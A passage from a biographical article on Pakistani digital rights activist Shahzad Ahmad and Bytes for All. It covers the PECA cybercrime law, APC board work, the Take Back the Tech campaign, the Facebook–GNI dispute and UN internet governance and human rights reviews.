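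The argument about protection has some merit. Azeem describes several convictions under the original act for blackmailing or harassing women, including an eight-year sentence for a university professor who made fake profiles to harass a colleague. But these convictions were possible before the 2025 amendment, so they do little to justify it. She also found that men accused of harassment had used PECA's defamation clause against the women who named them. Ahmad had predicted that the law would similarly punish victims from the Shia and Ahmadi religious minorities for speaking up, but Azeem does not document this.

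Ahmad's complaint about consultation is well supported. According to Azeem, the bill passed both houses and received the president's assent within a week, and the government showed no draft to the digital rights groups that asked to take part. The minister offered to consult people only about the detailed rules, after the law had passed. Azeem's account also supports Ahmad's remark about successive governments. Every government since 2016 has backed PECA while in power, and the opposition has always been against it.

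Azeem agrees with B4A that the regulator and the tribunal depend too heavily on the government, and she objects that appeals skip the High Courts, where ordinary people could better afford to bring a case. This is a serious loss because in 2022 the Islamabad High Court struck down an ordinance that had made it a crime to defame state institutions, the sort of ruling Ahmad was hoping for in 2011. The minister replied that people could still petition a High Court under the constitution. Azeem's comparison of the two versions of the act also shows a clause retained from 2016 that allows High Court appeals against some blocking orders, so some appeals to those courts may still be possible.

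Azeem does not endorse repeal, B4A's main demand. She treats it as one of three options, alongside better rules and selective amendments, and most of her recommendations assume the law will stay. She would replace prison terms for disinformation with civil fines, restore appeals to the High Courts and have parliament or the judiciary oversee appointments. She also asks parliament for a comprehensive data protection law, the usual basis for the kind of privacy commissioner Ahmad proposed eleven years earlier. The commission has protested against the arrests of journalists. It describes a stalemate between the government, which is unwilling to revise the amendment, and the journalists, civil society groups and judiciary that reject it.

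Repeal alone would not protect the government's critics. Two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, went to prison in January 2026 after a court convicted them under PECA over "anti-state" posts. The Supreme Court suspended their sentences on 17 September, but the police arrested them again within hours over a 2025 protest, according to a joint statement that Front Line Defenders published. On 29 October an anti-terrorism court sentenced them to ten years under anti-terrorism law and three under the penal code, according to a second joint statement.

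Pakistan's first National AI Policy was approved in July 2025. The chair of the committee behind it writes in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* that civil society helped to shape it, but no comment on the policy by Ahmad or B4A has been found. The January 2025 statement is also the latest document that names Ahmad as country director. Nothing suggests that he has left the post, but no source from 2026 confirms that he still holds it.

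## Work with APC and in international internet governance

A small organisation in Islamabad cannot easily influence what diplomats in Geneva decide about the internet. It needs money for travel, staff who know the procedures and accreditation to attend. An international network can provide these, while its local member provides facts about the country and the standing to speak about it. APC's *Networking for freedom online and offline* (2014) describes a project with B4A that aimed to link national campaigns to the UN Human Rights Council and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that discusses internet policy but takes no binding decisions.

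### A seat on APC's board

APC's members elected Ahmad and six others to its board on 20 March 2011 (APC, 2011). His term almost certainly ended on 8 June 2013, when members meeting in Barcelona chose a new board without him. APC (2013) gives the outgoing board's term as both 2011–2013 and 2011–2014, but the new board's three-year term was to end in 2016, which fits the earlier date. Cyber Dialogue's biography still listed him as a board member in 2014, but it was probably out of date.

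The board has all of APC's powers except those reserved for a council on which every member organisation has a seat. It decides on membership and important partnerships, and helps define the network's priorities. Ahmad therefore had a vote on how the whole network was run for a little over two years. Only the executive director is paid for serving on the board. Ahmad held no office by the end of the term, when other members were vice-chair, secretary, treasurer and convenor of the audit committee. No minutes have been found that connect him with a particular decision.

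### Take Back the Tech in Pakistan

Take Back the Tech! is an APC campaign that uses digital tools to oppose violence against women, including violence that involves technology, such as harassment by phone or on social networks. B4A started the Pakistani campaign in 2009 with P@SHA, the association of Pakistani software houses, and later led it alone.

At first B4A and P@SHA helped distribute small grants as part of an APC project in 12 countries. They called for proposals, and five projects received money, according to APC's *Announcement of TBTT Small Grants Awardees*. One was a training workshop for charities in Quetta. In another, the All Pakistan Women's Association worked with a language technology centre in Punjab. APC reported that survivors of violence were learning to tell their stories in digital form.

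B4A's own campaign combined publicity and training. Take Back the Tech! lists art by schoolchildren, radio shows, celebrity endorsements and conversations with tribal women in Sindh and Balochistan. Later activities included a guide to preventing and reporting online violence, a song about child marriage and a digital security session for an LGBT group.

On 7 March 2013 the campaign won the Innovative Campaign Award, one of five prizes for communications about violence against women from the foundation of the cosmetics company Avon. According to APC, the judges chose from more than 425 entries by 119 organisations in 46 countries. The actress Salma Hayek Pinault presented the prizes at the UN headquarters in New York, where Jan Moolman of APC accepted the award for B4A. The award included a $5,000 grant, according to Citizen Lab's *Bytes for All, Pakistan wins Avon Communication Award* (2013).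 The citation praised the campaign's materials and its use of public figures, which is not evidence that violence fell. B4A thanked seven campaigners by name, and Ahmad was only the contact for further information, so the prize was more for his organisation than for him.

B4A also researched online abuse. In a survey for its study of hate speech, more than 92% of respondents had come across such speech online and more than 51% said they had been targets, according to APC. These figures may be high partly because of who chose to answer.

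### APC-IMPACT

The APC-IMPACT project (India, Malaysia, Pakistan Advocacy for Change through Technology) brought together B4A, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and EMPOWER in Malaysia. APC coordinated a training course called Internet Rights Are Human Rights and trained instructors from the region. The three partners then ran the course in their own countries and helped local groups communicate more securely. EMPOWER's *About the APC IMPACT Project* lists activists, judges and national human rights institutions among the intended audience. B4A's study of internet freedom came out of this project.

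APC expected the partners to need different tactics. The Indian foundation often ran ICT4D projects jointly with government, so it could raise human rights with officials it already knew. APC thought this would be "far more difficult" in Pakistan and Malaysia, where governments had taken a hard line against internet freedom. There it preferred to approach bodies less directly tied to government, such as human rights commissions and bar councils. B4A's friendly review of Pakistan's IT policy in 2007 had been closer to the Indian approach, but by 2014 B4A was suing the state.

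The project's aims also included a website to record violations, contact with UN experts and consultations for UN reviews, according to APC (2016). APC had hoped for stronger national laws to protect rights online, but Pakistan's parliament passed PECA instead.

### The affiliations in his biography

Cyber Dialogue's 2014 biography of Ahmad lists six affiliations besides APC. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so this one is worth checking against other sources.

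The Cyber Stewards Network is the best documented. Citizen Lab has run it since 2012 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to its *Cyber Stewards Network 2013 Year in Review* (2014). The network supports researchers and activists in developing countries who want online security without a loss of rights. Ahmad was a member by March 2013, when Cyber Dialogue's *Cyber Stewards Join the Dialogue* (2013) listed him. The connection helped B4A, which two months later based its FinFisher suit on Citizen Lab's findings.

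Ahmad represented B4A at the regional network FORUM-ASIA. FORUM-ASIA called B4A its Pakistani member in a statement, carried by APC, on the murder of Sabeen Mahmud, an activist shot dead in Karachi in April 2015. The two organisations were still issuing joint statements in January 2025.

His place on Privacy International's advisory board is harder to confirm. SourceWatch's *Privacy International* shows that such a board existed in 2008, but no second source puts Ahmad on it. B4A did work with the group, contributing between 2014 and 2016 to the data protection sections of its *State of Privacy Pakistan* (2019). In the B4A report *Electronic Data Protection in Pakistan*, Gilani, Baloch and colleagues (2017) thanked Privacy International and APC for making their work possible.

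The other three entries, including the Diplo fellowship, are undated and not independently confirmed. ICANN's Non-Commercial Users Constituency represents civil society in ICANN's policymaking on domain names. Ahmad says the Policy Monitor won civil society a place on the policy advisory board for .pk, and his own place on the board may be that one.

### The letter about Facebook

On 4 July 2013, during the YouTube case, a PTA representative told the Lahore High Court that the government had an "arrangement" with Facebook to block pages at the PTA's direction. Ahmad's organisation, B4A, responded on 17 July with an open letter to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose member companies promise to protect free expression and privacy. Less than two months earlier, Facebook had announced that it was joining GNI. *Facebook allegedly has "secret censorship deal" with Pakistan* (Yasin, 2013)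 reports that B4A called the arrangement, if real, a "betrayal" of Pakistani users. B4A wanted GNI to review whether Facebook's dealings with Pakistan met GNI's principles.

Susan Morgan, executive director of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), spoke to Ahmad and replied in writing on 30 July. In *GNI Responds to Bytes For All, Pakistan* (2013), she relayed Facebook's statement that it removed material that broke its own rules. If an authority reported that something was illegal, Facebook said it checked the law and the authority's powers, then blocked the material only in that country. Morgan declined the review because GNI did not conduct reviews on request. New members had their first assessment after two years, and GNI was still working out how outsiders might raise complaints.

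B4A thus got an explanation but no investigation. Facebook's explanation was also consistent with much of what the PTA had claimed, since the dispute was mainly about how carefully Facebook checked the requests. Facebook went on to restrict 1,773 pieces of content in Pakistan in the first half of 2014 under local laws on blasphemy and criticism of the state, a figure B4A later took from the company's transparency report.

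### Who should govern the internet

That September, Pakistan spoke at the Human Rights Council for itself and ten other countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. It objected to mass surveillance, which the Snowden leaks had just exposed, as a violation of privacy. It then argued that the IGF had not achieved what it was meant to and proposed a new intergovernmental mechanism to govern the internet.

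B4A and APC welcomed the concern for privacy but opposed the proposal. Their *Response to Pakistan's submission to the 24th HRC* suggested that the eleven governments first disclose and review their own treatment of privacy. B4A and APC argued that internet policy touches too many subjects for one UN body to handle, and that rules agreed only by governments would conflict with multistakeholder policy-making, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part too. They also thought central control would not suit the internet's design, which leaves most functions to the devices at either end of a connection.

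It was a fair challenge to Pakistan, which was blocking YouTube at the time. But B4A and APC did not really answer the complaint about the IGF. They wanted "concrete and effective" multistakeholder mechanisms but did not name one that could have restrained American surveillance. Both sides cited the Tunis Agenda, the agreement from the 2005 World Summit on the Information Society. They could both do so because it calls for the internet's management to be "multilateral" and to involve companies and civil society fully.

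*Online surveillance becomes a priority for the Human Rights Council*, a second statement, which B4A wrote with Privacy International, was harsher. The two groups accused the eleven countries of using the debate to advance "their own agenda of oppression". They argued that human rights law already protected privacy and that the problem was states' failure to enforce it. They also wrote that a secret censorship arrangement between Facebook and Pakistan had been "exposed". In July B4A had qualified that claim with "if true", and Facebook's explanation since then had given it no reason to be more certain.

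### Forums and a conference at home

Ahmad appeared at several international meetings in 2013. In May he was on the opening panel of the Stockholm Internet Forum with Carl Bildt, the Swedish foreign minister, according to Citizen Lab's *Cyber Stewards at the Stockholm Internet Forum 2013* (2013). On 25 October, at the IGF in Bali, he joined a panel that Citizen Lab and Google Research hosted on measuring internet rights and openness. Centre for Internet and Society's *Civil society and Internet Governance* lists him as one of five speakers at a workshop on how civil society groups could find a useful role in internet governance. The 2016 Asia Pacific regional forum published a speaker profile of him (APrIGF, 2016). None of these sources reports what he said, so they show that he was invited but not that he had influence. The "Ahmed Shahzad" on the IGF's website is a different person, a telecom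 engineer.

In Bali, Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, was more critical of multistakeholder policy-making than B4A had been a month earlier. He complained that the term "has become an empty euphemism" because many who use it do not practise it (Citizen Lab, 2013).

B4A tried to practise it in Islamabad on 26 and 27 February 2015, when it brought officials, activists, journalists and business leaders together for the Pakistan Cyberspace Conference. Citizen Lab's *Ron Deibert at Pakistan Cyberspace conference* (2015) reports that Deibert gave a keynote speech. According to APC, one conclusion was that Pakistan needed an internet governance policy. But the government's own process stayed closed, and two months later Ahmad was complaining about the government's secrecy over the cybercrime bill.

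### The UN review of 2017

Every few years the Human Rights Council examines each country's record in the Universal Periodic Review. Other governments ask questions and make recommendations, and civil society groups can submit evidence beforehand. In 2012 Pakistan received 166 recommendations, including one from the Netherlands to lift restrictions on internet access. So B4A had some reason to hope that a foreign government would take up its concerns in 2017.

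Bytes for All, APC and FORUM-ASIA published *Human Rights Review* in 2017 with the support of 13 Pakistani organisations, after consultations that about 30 people attended. The three groups reported that the PTA was blocking more than 80,000 websites and that unidentified people had abducted at least five online activists early that year. One of them, Waqas Goraya, said after his release that a state institution linked to the military had held and tortured him.

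Their 31 recommendations included repealing the Official Secrets Act of 1923, ending mobile and internet shutdowns, and removing "glory of Islam" and several other grounds for restricting speech from Article 19 of the constitution. They acknowledged that PECA contained protections for women, and asked for changes to it, including limits on the PTA's blocking powers, rather than its repeal. They also proposed federal and provincial privacy commissions, an idea Ahmad had argued for in 2015.

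The section on blasphemy is less careful. The groups wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of cases from 1987 to 2016 were against Ahmadis, Christians and Hindus, but their own figures add up to 740 defendants from these minorities, against a total of 1,479 cases, or about half. That is still far above the minorities' share of the population.

B4A, APC and four other groups made a separate submission on surveillance. Bytes for All's *Privacy Rights Under the Lens* (2017) cites two intelligence agencies' admissions to the Supreme Court in 2015 that they were monitoring nearly 6,000 and 7,000 phone lines a month, respectively. It also describes more than 1,900 cameras in Islamabad that could recognise faces and were linked to the national identity database. The FinFisher suit was still pending four years after B4A filed it, which is the last known status given in the submission.

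The coalition repeated the call for a privacy commission. It also asked for more powers for the National Commission for Human Rights, including authority over law enforcement institutions, which would have partly addressed Ahmad's 2015 objection.
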